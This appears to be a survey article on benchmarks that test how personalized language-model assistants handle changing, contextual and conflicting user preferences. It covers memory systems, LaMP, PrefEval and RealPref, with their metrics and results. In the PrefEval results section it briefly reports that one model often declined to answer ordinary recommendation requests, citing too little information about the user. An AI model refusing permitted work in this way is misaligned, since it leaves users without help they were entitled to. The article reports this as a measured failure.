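# Benchmarks for changing and conflicting user preferences in personalized language models

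## What these benchmarks test and how a preference can change or conflict

A personalized assistant is a chatbot that keeps a record of each user, so it can answer the same request differently for different users. Such assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the results. Since 2023, several research groups have built benchmarks that measure how well a model uses a user's record.

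In this field, a preference is what a user wants from an assistant or from the world, as recorded or inferred from what they say and do. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) observed that work on personalization largely assumed that preferences stay the same. Newer benchmarks drop that assumption. Their users replace one preference with another, want different things depending on who they are with, switch back and forth, or have records that contradict each other.

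### How a personalized assistant works

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives a homely example. A user once mentions liking Thai food, and ChatGPT may take that into account the next time the user asks what to have for lunch. Between the remark and the lunch suggestion lies some machinery, which Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*, describe with a short formula. A personalized model produces the response y that is most probable given both the query q and the user's data C:

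y = argmax P(y | q, C)

The data can include past dialogues, reviews, ratings or a plain description of the user. Many systems pass only part of it to the model. A function, which Liu and colleagues call φ, extracts what seems relevant from the data C, and the system adds the result, φ(C), to the query. The function may be a summarizer that condenses the user's history into a few sentences, or a search tool that retrieves the stored records closest to the request. Liu and colleagues note that summaries can lose information and searches can return irrelevant records.

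A user's profile is the stored description of them that the model consults when it answers. A memory system is software that extracts facts from past conversations, stores them and later supplies some of them to the model. Assistants need a memory system because a model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, and a remark about diet may be hard to find in hours of conversation about programming.

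*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. After each exchange, a language model reads the two new messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary, and extracts candidate facts. For each candidate, the system finds the ten most similar stored memories. The model then adds the fact, updates an existing memory with more detail, deletes a memory that the new fact contradicts, or does nothing.

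The delete operation applies the newest-value rule, under which the most recent statement of a preference replaces all earlier ones. Another memory system, LightMem, applies the rule more bluntly by instructing the model to delete the older entry whenever two entries directly conflict (*Auto-Dreamer*, 2026, reprints the instructions).

In April 2026, Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) announced that the software would no longer overwrite old facts, because overwrites had sometimes erased information that mattered later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, "your old neighborhood" still refers to New York, so the system now keeps both facts. According to the company's upgrade guide, retrieval will rank the most relevant and current information first. The bias toward the newest value has therefore moved from storage to lookup.

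Consumer products differ in what they store. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as short notes, which the model wrote mainly when a user asked it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 version, a background process that uses past chats to rewrite the user's profile, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" after the trip. Users can read and correct a summary of the profile. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves separate topics as the user chats, and the user can open, edit or delete each one.

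### The parts of a benchmark

A typical test case has a history, a query, an answer key and a scoring rule. In one example from PrefEval, which Zhao, Hong and colleagues introduced in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), the history starts with a user saying "I don't like jazz" and continues with unrelated conversation. In the query, which comes last, the user asks for travel recommendations for New Orleans. Zhao and colleagues wrote their queries so that a generic reply would tend to break the stated preference, and a generic reply to this one would probably include jazz clubs. The answer key is the response or value that the benchmark counts as correct, in this case suggestions that leave jazz out. The scoring rule turns the model's response into a mark.

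Multiple choice is the easiest format to score. The model picks from four or five responses, one correct and the rest distractors. The content of the distractors determines which mistakes the test can detect. In PersonaMem (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, *Know Me, Respond to Me*, 2025), the wrong options are based on outdated or irrelevant information about the user. When a preference has changed, *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) includes the user's earlier preference among the options, so researchers can tell when a model answers from the old one. "Distractor" can also mean an irrelevant item placed among relevant ones. Each test case in TANGLE (Yang, Xu and colleagues, *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, 2026) mixes the memories that matter with six such items, all on the same general subject.

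Other benchmarks let the model write freely and use a second language model, called a model judge, to grade the response. The judge in PrefEval checks whether the response violates the preference, acknowledges it, invents a different one, and helps the user at all. The judge in CUPID rates from 1 to 10 how well the response satisfies the preference. A judge can also grade against a description of good conduct without needing a single correct response, whereas a standard multiple-choice question needs one correct option. The scoring method therefore limits the kinds of conflict a benchmark can contain.

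Most of the histories are invented. Language models make up simulated users from written personas and also write the conversations. Li and colleagues explain that nobody can observe the preference behind a real conversation, and the same conversation is consistent with several preferences, so real data cannot provide a certain answer key. If a program sets the preference first and then writes the conversation from it, the correct answer is already known. Kim and colleagues add that invented data lets them control the difficulty, but they concede that it may not fully represent real users, so it is unclear whether simulated users vary as real ones do. LaMP, the oldest of these benchmarks, works differently. In one of its tasks, as *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) describes it, the model predicts the rating from 1 to 5 that a user gives a product.

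### Four situations

In an especially clear example from Jiang and colleagues, a user likes pizza, then discovers a gluten allergy and starts to look for gluten-free food. The preference for pizza is now superseded, meaning that the user once held it and has since replaced it. When the user next asks for food recommendations, the history determines one right answer, and the newest-value rule gives that answer.

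Other cases are less clear, because a later statement does not always replace an earlier one. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated pattern as a possible change. It also separates lasting preferences from interests that expire with a trip or a purchase. Users do not always announce a change, either. One user in HorizonBench enjoys Socratic discussion but prefers direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive, and never states the new preference. The answer key still holds one value because the program that wrote the history set it, but someone who read only the conversations might have little more than the new job to infer it from.

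A contextual preference holds in some situations and not in others. CUPID gives the example of a researcher who writes papers with two collaborators. The researcher wants drafts with Dr. Chen to focus on classical methods, after past disagreements, but embraces computational methods with Dr. Park, who argued for them. Both preferences still hold, regardless of which came up last. If a request names the collaborator, the history determines one right answer. If the researcher asks only for help with "my paper", more than one answer could be right, and a good response either asks which paper or gives advice for each case. Requests in CUPID name the context, while those in TANGLE leave it out.

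A preference can also stay the same but not apply to a particular request, as when a user who enjoys a playful tone needs a formal letter. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether models avoid applying preferences in such cases. *PairPref* (2026) distinguishes this problem of whether to apply a preference at all from the problem in CUPID of which of several preferences fits the context.

Yang and colleagues invented a user named Ethan, a retired accountant who keeps changing how he tracks his budget. He logs every expense for about three weeks, gives up, and for six weeks only checks his bank balance. A second attempt at detailed logging lasts two weeks, and a third, with category budgets, lasts ten days. His income has not changed, and switching apps has not helped. He then asks for the smartest way to set up a budget tracking system. Ethan has an oscillating preference, meaning one that has reversed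 repeatedly without settling, and his history does not determine one right answer. His most recent detailed system is an especially poor guide because each attempt has been shorter than the one before. Yang and colleagues say the assistant should point out the cycle, ask what makes the logging a burden, and only then propose a small experiment that Ethan can easily undo.

In the last situation, records from different sources disagree. Amina owns a grocery store and wants to confirm whether her bank account is a business account. A branch representative and a phone agent have both told her that it is, but her accountant has a printed summary that classifies it as personal. Her history does not determine the answer, and two spoken assurances do not outweigh a document just because there are two of them. She needs a written statement from the bank. Disagreements like this are often about a fact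 about the user more than a preference, but the assistant receives them in the same form as conflicting preferences, as stored entries with incompatible values for the same thing.

Yang and colleagues trace the conflicts in TANGLE to missing information about the context, the phase of the cycle, or the reliability of the sources. The request does not include this information, and the stored memories cannot provide it.

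### Flattening

Flattening means storing or acting on a single value when the user's preference varies by context, is unsettled, or is in conflict. A profile that reads "prefers classical methods" flattens the preferences of the researcher with two collaborators. The model also flattens them if it reads a full record of both collaborations and still recommends only classical methods for an unnamed paper. In the formula above, flattening can occur inside φ, when the system builds or searches the profile, or after φ, when the model answers.

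A summary can drop detail harmlessly, without flattening a preference, if that detail never changes the answer. Mem0's announcement describes a user who orders pad thai from the same restaurant every Friday for two months. Eight separate records of this are less useful for booking a dinner than one line recording that the user loves Thai food and has a regular Friday place. Let A(q, H) be the set of responses that would suit the user, given request q and full history H, and let S be the summary. The summary is harmless for a matter if A(q, S) = A(q, H) for every request q about that matter. Because A(q, H) is a set, the test also covers cases with no single right answer, where the suitable responses include a question or a conditional suggestion.

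This test is demanding because it covers "every request." Greg, a firefighter in TANGLE, drinks only when he has no duties the next morning. He usually drinks on Fridays and Saturdays and abstains on other nights, but he drinks on a Wednesday when Thursday is free and declines on a Friday before an early equipment check. The summary "drinks at weekends" fits his usual pattern but gives the wrong advice on some nights. It attaches the two values to the wrong condition, though it is not flattening in the strict sense, since it still holds both.

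Correct updating drops a preference the user has given up. Once the allergy is known, a profile that stores one value for that preference is accurate, because only one still applies. But correct updating and flattening can be the same operation. If a memory system holds "focus on classical methods" and then receives "use computational methods", a rule that deletes whatever the latest statement contradicts will treat the researcher exactly as it treats the pizza lover. The deletion is right only if the user has given up the old preference, and the two statements alone may not reveal that. Other fixed rules have the same weakness. Choosing the most frequent value, or always trusting one type of source, also commits to a single value by design, as Yang and colleagues point out, though a majority rule can end in a tie.

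Discounting isolated contradictions, as *PersonaMem-v3* does, is still a sensible default, because an assistant that preserved every stray contradiction and asked about each one would be tiresome to use. The policy is harmless when the contradicting remark was a slip, but it flattens two preferences into one when the remark was the first sign of a second context. Keeping both values does not solve the problem by itself. A store that only adds entries will hold both of the researcher's preferences, but a model that acts on whichever entry ranks first will still flatten them when it answers.

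### The benchmarks

In order of date, with the month of the version described where there is one:

- LaMP (2023) has models predict a user's recorded choices and imitate the user's writing.
- PrefEval (February 2025) tests whether a model follows a stated preference across a long conversation, including when another preference contradicts it.
- PersonaMem (April 2025) follows simulated users who say that their preferences have changed.
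- CUPID (August 2025) gives simulated users opposite preferences in different contexts.
- BenchPreS (March 2026) tests whether a model leaves out stored preferences that do not suit the recipient of a message.
- TANGLE (August 2026) consists of conflicts with no single right answer.
- PairPref (September 2026) keeps one preference constant and varies whether the situation calls for it.
- HorizonBench (November 2026) changes preferences through life events, without the user announcing the new value.

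Even a demanding memory benchmark does not penalize flattening if a model can answer every question correctly by storing one value per matter. The question for each of the eight benchmarks is therefore whether a model that stores only one value per matter would lose marks.

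## LaMP: predicting a user's recorded choices and writing

LaMP, short for Language Model Personalization, takes its data from records that real people left behind, such as films they tagged, products they reviewed and headlines they wrote. Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *LaMP*, define a user's profile as a list of past inputs, each paired with what the user produced or approved in response:

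P = {(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₘ, yₘ)}

The model receives this profile and a new input x, and must predict y, the user's actual response. Nobody asks the users what they want, so a high score means that the model predicted their behavior, which may not reflect a preference.

### The seven tasks

Salemi and colleagues posted LaMP in April 2023 and last revised the paper in June 2024. The benchmark has three tasks on predicting a user's choices and four on predicting their writing.

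| Task | What the model receives | Answer key | Source of the data | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | A paper by the user and two candidate references | The reference the user cited | Citation Network Dataset | Accuracy |
| Movie tagging | A description of a film | The user's tag, out of 15 | MovieLens | Accuracy, F1 |
| Product rating | The text of a review | The user's score, from 1 to 5 | Amazon | Mean absolute error, root mean squared error |
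| News headline | An article | The author's headline | HuffPost | ROUGE |
| Scholarly title | An abstract | The author's title | Citation Network Dataset | ROUGE |
| Email subject | An email | The sender's subject line | Avocado email collection | ROUGE |
| Tweet paraphrase | A tweet as reworded by ChatGPT | The original tweet | Sentiment140 | ROUGE |

Movie tagging replaced an earlier task in which the model sorted news articles into categories. Researchers still run experiments on the earlier task, and the most careful study of what LaMP measures uses it.

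The emails come from a private collection, so language models are unlikely to have been trained on them. The other six tasks use mostly public web data, and Salemi and colleagues warn that some of it may be in models' training data. A model that has memorized a headline can reproduce it without having learned anything about its author.

### From a history to a score

Suppose an Amazon customer has written 189 reviews. (The product-rating task includes only customers with at least 100 reviews, and its profiles average 188 entries.) The benchmark picks one review at random, in this case a complaint that a strap broke after a month, and hides its score. The other 188 reviews and their scores form the customer's profile.

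All 188 reviews together would not fit in the context window of a 2023 model, so a search tool retrieves perhaps the four most similar to the new one. A template formats each as "2 is the score for [text of the old review]". The model uses these and the new review to predict a whole-number score. If it predicts 3 and the customer gave 2, the error is 1.

Two formulas combine the errors over n items, where y is the user's score and ŷ is the model's:

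Mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |ŷ − y|

Root mean squared error = √[(1/n) Σ (ŷ − y)²]

Lower is better for both, and the second penalizes large errors more heavily. For movie tags, accuracy is the share of tags the model gets right. F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it assigns a tag) with recall (how often it assigns the tag when the user did). Averaging F1 over the tags keeps a model from scoring well by getting only the common ones right.

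ROUGE compares the model's text with the user's. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the user wrote "City Council Delays Vote on Bike Lanes" and the model writes "Council Delays Bike Lane Vote", the two share four words, and their longest shared sequence has three. Combining precision and recall gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.67 and a ROUGE-L of 0.50. "Why Bike Lanes Must Wait" would get a ROUGE-1 of 0.33, even if it sounded more like the author. Salemi and colleagues concede that such metrics do not take the user into account and may not suit personalized writing.

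Each task has a user-based split and a time-based split. The user-based split puts different people in the training and test sets, so it measures how well a system serves new users. The time-based split tests the model on each user's most recent items and uses older ones as the profile, which is closer to how an assistant works with a returning user.

In the first experiments, in 2023 and 2024, Salemi and colleagues trained FlanT5-base, a small model with 250 million parameters, on each task. In the user-based split, its accuracy on the citation task rose from 51.8% without a profile to 73.4% with retrieved profile entries in the prompt. Across the benchmark, profiles improved the trained model by 23.5% on average, and larger models without task training by 12.2%. Product rating improved little in absolute terms because the review itself contains most of the information required to predict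 the rating. The small model's mean absolute error on this task fell from 0.275 without any history to 0.236 with the best use of the profile.

### One answer per item

LaMP does not label preferences as changed, contextual or conflicting. Its correct answer is whatever the user did on that occasion. If a reviewer has become harder to please, or is stricter about electronics than about books, the benchmark records only the next score. PersonaMem, by contrast, labels the preferences that its users say have changed.

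For simplicity, the movie task includes only users who gave a film a single tag, which also removes variation, since no user in it tags one film as both "sci-fi" and "dark comedy". In the user-based version of product rating, the profile can contain reviews that the customer wrote after the one whose rating the model must predict, so this version is a poor test of whether a model follows a change over time.

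The time-based split keeps entries in chronological order. On its validation data, profiles built from the most recent entries worked best for product ratings and headlines, while profiles built from entries chosen by text similarity worked better for the other five tasks. Recent entries may have helped because some users' habits changed, or because people review similar products or cover the same news story within a short period, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

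The choice of metric also matters, because squared error can favor predicting an average rating that the user never gave. Suppose a user's ratings are 5, 5, 1 and 1, and the model has no review text or other information that explains the differences. A model that always predicts 3 is off by 2 every time, so its root mean squared error is 2. A model that always predicts 5 is right twice and off by 4 twice, so its error is √[(0 + 0 + 16 + 16)/4], or about 2.83. For any constant prediction c, the mean squared error for this user is 4 + (c − 3)², which is smallest at the mean rating of 3.

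Mean absolute error is 2 for both models. It is lowest at the median, so when one of the two ratings is more common, always answering with that rating gives the lowest error. If the ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 1, always answering 5 would give a mean absolute error of 1, against 1.5 for always answering 4. Squared error would still be lower for 4. Neither metric gives credit for recognizing that the user is divided.

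In practice, the review text often shows which kind of rating the user gave, so a model can use the reasons given for a low score instead of predicting an average rating. The two metrics can still rank real systems differently. When Salemi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the users' histories in the user-based split, its mean absolute error on ratings fell from 0.706 to 0.620, but its root mean squared error rose from 0.972 to 1.049 because large errors made up more of the total.

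### Testing with another user's history

A model may score higher with a user's profile without having learned about the person, because the profile also contains examples of the task and of the subjects that tend to come up. Researchers can check for this with a wrong-user control, in which they replace the user's history with someone else's and measure the drop in accuracy. The drop is hard to interpret, though, because another person's history usually covers different topics as well.

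Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (November 2026). They used the retired news task, which has 15 categories, and tested on 1,605 articles from 323 users. They kept the language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fixed and trained an add-on that compresses the first six items of a user's history into eight lists of numbers, which the model uses to classify articles. They averaged the results of three training runs, each from a different random starting point.

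They then replaced the user's history without retraining the system. The replacement was a random user's history, the history of a user with similar articles, or a synthetic profile of other people's articles that together resembled the user's own. The strictest synthetic profile also matched the category of each original article. For comparison, they also trained a separate model without any history.

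| History supplied | Accuracy | Points below own history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| Synthetic, matched on text and categories | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| Synthetic, matched on text | 78.2% | 1.2 |
| None, in a model trained without history | 77.1% | 2.3 |
| The user's own category labels, without the articles | 76.7% | 2.7 |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| None, removed only for the test | 74.5% | 4.8 |
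| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |
| A random user's category labels, without the articles | 68.0% | 11.4 |

The right user's history improves the score by 2.3 points over a model trained without history. Substituting a random user's history lowers the score by 10.1 points, which overstates the benefit of personalization. Most of that drop is damage from misleading information, since the system then scores 7.9 points below the model trained without history. Removing the history only for the test also makes the benefit look twice as large as it is, because that system was trained to rely on the history.

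Category labels explain much of the rest. Given six labels and no article text, the system scored 8.7 points higher with the user's own labels than with a random user's, which is 86% of the 10.1-point gap between the user's own full history and a random user's. From a list such as "politics, politics, business", the model can predict the likely topic of a user's next article with little other information about the person.

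The user's own history outperformed the strictest synthetic profile by 0.9 points. One method of estimating the uncertainty gives a range of 0.1 to 1.8 points for this advantage, and another gives −0.3 to 2.1. The 0.9-point difference is not an exact measure of how much knowing the person helps, because articles matched this closely may come from people who share the user's preferences. The matching could therefore have removed personal information along with the topic.

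Most of the test users had also appeared in training. To see whether this mattered, Romanova and colleagues split the users into two groups, trained on one and tested on both. Using a user's own history rather than a similar user's gave an advantage of 3.2 points for users in the training group and 0.65 for new ones. The interval for new users runs from −1.1 to 2.2, which is consistent with a modest benefit or none. Part of the advantage for users in the training group may arise because their histories identify them and the system has learned their usual categories.

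On the other tasks, results with the user's own history and with a random user's differed by only 0.07 percentage points on citations, 0.010 in mean absolute error on ratings, 0.0064 in ROUGE-1 on headlines and 0.0002 on scholarly titles. Differences this small also appeared between training runs. In a small trial on the current movie task with new users, the system scored 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with no history. Having a history helped, but whose it was made little difference. The trial had only one training run and did not include a model trained without history.

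These near-zero results may reflect the system more than LaMP. Salemi and colleagues had found clear gains on citations by searching the whole profile for relevant papers, and six compressed items may lose information the task needs. The main experiment is also limited to a retired task and short histories, and its method cannot hold topic, style and preference fixed separately. It still shows that a drop under a random swap is poor evidence of personalization unless researchers also report results for a model trained without history and for new users.

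Earlier results seem to conflict with this. In *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) gave FlanT5-base one extra entry per request on six LaMP tasks. A relevant entry from other users' profiles helped on movie tagging and scholarly titles but hurt on the other four. A relevant entry from the user's own profile helped on almost all the tasks. The researchers concluded that personal information matters more than similarity to the request.

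Other experiments separated the inputs and outputs in user profiles and paired inputs from one source with outputs from another. Past outputs (the user's tags, headlines and titles) mattered more than past inputs, and the two usually did not need to match. On movie tagging, dropping the film descriptions made room for more tags and raised F1 from 0.571 to 0.626. Product rating was the exception, because scores mean little without their reviews.

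Although the two studies draw different conclusions, both find that much of the benefit comes from a list of past outputs. Wu and colleagues call this personalization because the outputs belong to the user, while Romanova and colleagues show that similar outputs from other people can work nearly as well, at least on news. A user who often chooses "dark comedy" may have a particular understanding of the term, or may just watch many dark comedies. Either could produce the same list of tags, and the list can improve a model's predictions in both cases.

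Two other papers from 2026 find that a user's own records do contain information that other users' records lack. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replaced users' records with similar ones from other users, and an index of quality across six LaMP tasks fell from 100 to 99.1. The profile's contribution to the probability of the correct answer fell further, by about two-fifths. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) calculated which internal adjustment would reduce the model's errors on a user's history, then checked whether the same adjustment would help with that user's new requests. On average, it helped more than adjustments from other users, even those with matching labels. This test measures the direction of an adjustment, and a better direction may add little accuracy.

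Sui and colleagues also measured how useful a set of shared adjustments was for each request. Differences between requests from the same user accounted for 82.7% of the variation in usefulness on movie tagging and 61.3% on news. An adjustment that helps a user with one film may not help with the next, which is evidence against giving each user a single fixed correction.

### LaMP in 2026

LaMP is still widely used. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) calls it the standard testbed for methods that personalize a model through its prompt. Most researchers leave out the email task because its data are not freely available, and report results on the public validation sets because the test answers are not public. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) follows this practice with the six remaining tasks. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses only the headline,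 title and tweet tasks. In October 2026, Sui and colleagues still included the retired news task in their tests.

Newer models do not always beat the original LaMP scores. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on the time-based split and reached 53.9% on movie tagging and a mean absolute error of 0.269 on ratings. The much smaller FlanT5-base did better in the original paper, with 66.1% and 0.250. The comparison is rough because FlanT5-base had been trained on each task and Qwen3.5-9B had not, but it suggests that training on how MovieLens users apply 15 tags can matter more than general ability. Using more of a user's history does not reliably help either. When the number of retrieved records was fixed, quality peaked at five records and fell by 0.8 points at ten, while the share of requests on which the profile did harm rose from 23.2% to 31.7%.

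*LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to longer texts. It tests models on completing emails and writing abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts, and scores the results with ROUGE and with METEOR, a related measure that also accepts synonyms. In the review task, the model receives the user's rating and a summary of the user's experience, so it only has to express a given opinion as the user would.

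One version of LongLaMP tests each user's latest text against a profile of earlier ones, and Kumar and colleagues present it as a way to evaluate changes in style. But the dataset doesn't label the users whose style changed, and the Reddit posts have no dates, so the researchers assigned them at random. A system could raise its average score by improving only on users whose style hasn't changed.

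*Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) uses five tasks from the two benchmarks and treats ROUGE as a stand-in for the user's true preference. Using ROUGE this way assumes that people want text close to what they once wrote. That may hold for a columnist with a settled style, but someone who asks an assistant for help with a title may well want a better one than they would have written.

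A gain on LaMP shows that a user's records helped to predict what that user did next. Without the comparisons above, it does not show that the model learned a preference rather than a topic or a common label. It also reveals little about flattening. On the news task, Romanova and colleagues tested a rule that stores one value per user, the most frequent category in that user's training examples, and always predicts it. The rule was right 67.5% of the time without reading the article, compared with 47.6% for always predicting the most common category overall. It scores lower than a model that reads the article, but it is wrong whenever the user writes in a different category, whether or not any preference has changed.

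## PrefEval: following a stated preference when another contradicts it

PrefEval tests whether a model still acts on a preference many messages after the user states it or hints at it, whereas LaMP takes preferences from what people did. Most of the benchmark gives each user a single preference, but in one smaller experiment the user expresses two that contradict each other.

### Three ways to reveal a preference

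Zhao and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of a preference and a query on 20 everyday topics such as restaurants, fashion and pets. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2024, wrote about 10,000 candidates. Human labelers and language models then removed queries that contradicted the preference outright or already fitted it. The remaining pairs work like the jazz and New Orleans example. In one, a user with a phobia of birds asks for an interactive apartment pet. In another, a user with a severe peanut allergy asks for authentic restaurants in Thailand.

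Each preference appears in three forms, which makes 3,000 test cases. The explicit form is a single sentence, such as "I don't like jazz." In the choice form, the assistant offers several options and the user reveals a preference by picking one. In one example, the assistant suggests four video games, three of them with pixel art, and the user picks the fourth and says the others don't quite appeal. The user might have wanted an open-world game rather than disliked pixel art, and Zhao and colleagues concede that a choice does not identify a preference with certainty. In the persona form, the user mentions the preference in passing during four to eight turns about something else. For example, a school librarian planning a reading event mentions wanting a café with gluten-free snacks because of a severe intolerance.

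The unrelated conversation between the preference and the query comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. Ten turns, each with a user message and a reply, total about 3,000 tokens. The longest conversations have 300 turns and about 103,000 tokens. In most experiments, the preference comes at the start of the conversation.

### Four checks and four errors

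In the main task, the model writes a free response and Claude 3 Sonnet, as the judge, makes each of the four checks separately with a yes or no. A response counts as acknowledging a preference even if it names the wrong one. Certain combinations of answers count as errors, shown here with invented replies to the New Orleans query:

| Error | Violates? | Acknowledges? | Wrong preference? | Helpful? | Example |
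|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Yes | No | – | Yes | Lists jazz clubs as it would for anyone |
| Hallucinated preference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Since you love live music," then jazz clubs |
| Inconsistent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Notes the dislike of jazz, then suggests a jazz club |
| Unhelpful | No | Either | – | No | Asks what the user likes and suggests nothing |

A response passes if it contains none of these errors. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of the judgments by hand and found 5% of them wrong.

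A response can pass without showing that the model remembered the preference. If the user dislikes jazz, a list of museums and streetcar rides passes even if the model left out jazz by luck. A response that invents a different preference also passes if it avoids jazz, because an invented preference counts as an error only when the response also violates the real one.

The judge's instructions also allow a conflicting suggestion if the response acknowledges the preference and explains why it includes the suggestion or how to avoid the conflict. They do not specify how to judge a response that acknowledges the dislike and then lists a jazz club without explanation. Zhao and colleagues report inconsistent errors, so the judge evidently counts at least some such responses as violations. Researchers still use the same checks, and *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*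 (October 2026) reprints two of them.

In the multiple-choice version, one of the four options respects the preference and the other three break it, so guessing would score 25%. This version is much easier than free response. After about 3,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, six models scored between 42% and 74% on explicit preferences without extra prompting, while their free responses passed 10% to 17% of the time. The two versions still rank models and methods similarly, with a correlation of 0.73.

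### Results from 2025

The original paper tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so its scores are out of date. Its main result was that most models' accuracy fell below 10% after only ten turns when the prompt contained no instruction about preferences. The detailed figures for explicit preferences are slightly higher, with the six main models averaging between 9.7% and 17.4% over all 20 topics. The main result matches the figures for the restaurant topic, where five of the six models scored below 10%, and for the persona form, where the averages ranged from 5.8% to 10.7%.

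Because a generic answer to these queries usually violates the user's stated preference, a model that ignores that preference should score close to zero. Scores of about 10% therefore mean that the models mostly gave the answer they would have given any user.

Models that failed to follow a preference had not necessarily lost it. Zhao and colleagues added one sentence after the query, telling the model to consider the earlier discussion and answer in line with the user's preference. At ten turns, this reminder raised Claude 3 Sonnet's average from 13.4% to 99.0% and raised the average for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, from 9.7% to 84.5%. The larger Llama 3 70B reached only 45.7%. The reminder did about as well as or better than more elaborate prompts that asked the model to criticize its own draft or gave it worked examples.

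Longer conversations weakened the effect. At 300 turns, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 8.1% without the reminder and 54.9% with it. A search tool that retrieved the five exchanges most similar to the query did better, at 69.8%. Zhao and colleagues also tested some stronger models, on restaurant queries only:

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
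| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The results for o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, separate two kinds of failure. At 300 turns it could find the preference almost every time but seldom did so unprompted. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the preference at ten turns when reminded, but at 300 turns the reminder no longer helped. (All these scores are consistent with a set of 56 queries, so its drop from 9% to 5% would be a difference of two responses.)

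Reminders made unaware errors rarer, but models that could not recall the preference sometimes made one up. Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer, on the grounds that it had too little information about the user. Both problems grew as conversations got longer.

### RealPref and newer models

There seem to be no PrefEval results for the leading models of late 2026. *REAR* (2026) gives scores of 73.2 and 76.5 on explicit preferences for two methods that use extra computation to search among candidate responses. These scores depend on the methods as well as the underlying model, so they are not comparable with the 2025 scores for unaided models.

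RealPref, a similar benchmark, provides better evidence. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used it in *Towards Natural Personalization* to test GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and five other models. It has 100 simulated users, each with ten preferences and three more that a model could infer from those ten. Guo and colleagues consider PrefEval's implicit forms too easy, since the librarian names the intolerance outright. In RealPref's hardest form, the preference emerges over several conversations. For example, a user plans to start a gym routine, later admits to zoning out on the treadmill, and then returns delighted after joining a dance flash mob.

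Claude Sonnet 4 judged the free responses on a scale from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, alignment with it and general quality. With about 37,000 tokens of history, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored well above the other models. Their scores fell when users were less direct and when histories were longer. The user's directness made little difference to the scores of several other models. Guo and colleagues suggest that these models did not search for preferences at all.

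The position of the preference mattered too. The GPT-5 models' scores dropped further when Guo and colleagues moved unrelated conversation to the end of the history while keeping its length at 142,000 tokens.

RealPref also has true-or-false questions, in which the user asks whether a particular suggestion would suit them. On a sample of these, with preferences in the hardest form, GPT-5 mini was right 81.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 67.9%, while guessing would score 50%. The clues were clear enough that, given only the relevant conversations, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the weaker models in the study, answered 95% of the same kind of question correctly, and people got 96% on a multiple-choice version.

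Reminders still helped in 2026. With a reminder, most models outside the GPT-5 family scored higher on preferences they had to infer than they did without one on preferences the user had revealed. Models' failure to use the information they have about a user has therefore persisted since 2024, though GPT-5 is more than a year old and its successors may do better.

Guo and colleagues also found a weakness in multiple-choice tests of this kind. Without seeing any history, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the right option 56.3% of the time, more than twice the rate of guessing. On true-or-false questions, also without history, it scored 54.6%, close to chance. A model can find the multiple-choice answer by picking the option that differs from the rest. For example, when a user dislikes gym workouts, three options describe workouts and one describes dancing. PrefEval's wrong options all break the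 stated preference, so the same shortcut may have inflated its multiple-choice scores.

RealPref leaves changing and conditional preferences to future work. The gym user is willing at first but develops a settled dislike, and the answer key contains only the dislike. For a user who prefers one thing to another, the scoring guide assigns a 3 for alignment to a response that suggests both, and at least a 4 to one that suggests only the favorite. This makes sense for a user with a firm preference, but the lower-scoring response might be better for a user who is torn between the two.

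### The contradiction experiment

Zhao and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a contradicting preference for each original one in five topics. They placed both in a fixed 100-turn conversation, always with the contradicting preference before the original. They kept the query and answer key for the original preference. In the jazz example, the user might say "I love jazz", later say "I don't like jazz", and finally ask about New Orleans, in which case the correct response leaves jazz out.

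PrefEval tested adherence to a user's original preference in three kinds of conversation. Adherence was lowest when the original preference stood alone, higher when the conversation also contained a non-conflicting preference, and highest when it contained a contradicting one. In a related experiment, preferences on other topics were scattered through the conversation, and the model was asked about the first one. Adherence to it rose with the number of other preferences.

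The PrefEval paper's explanation is that additional preferences draw the model's attention to preferences in general, so that it treats them all as constraints on its response. The paper concludes that contradictions strengthen a model's ability to track and adapt to changing preferences.

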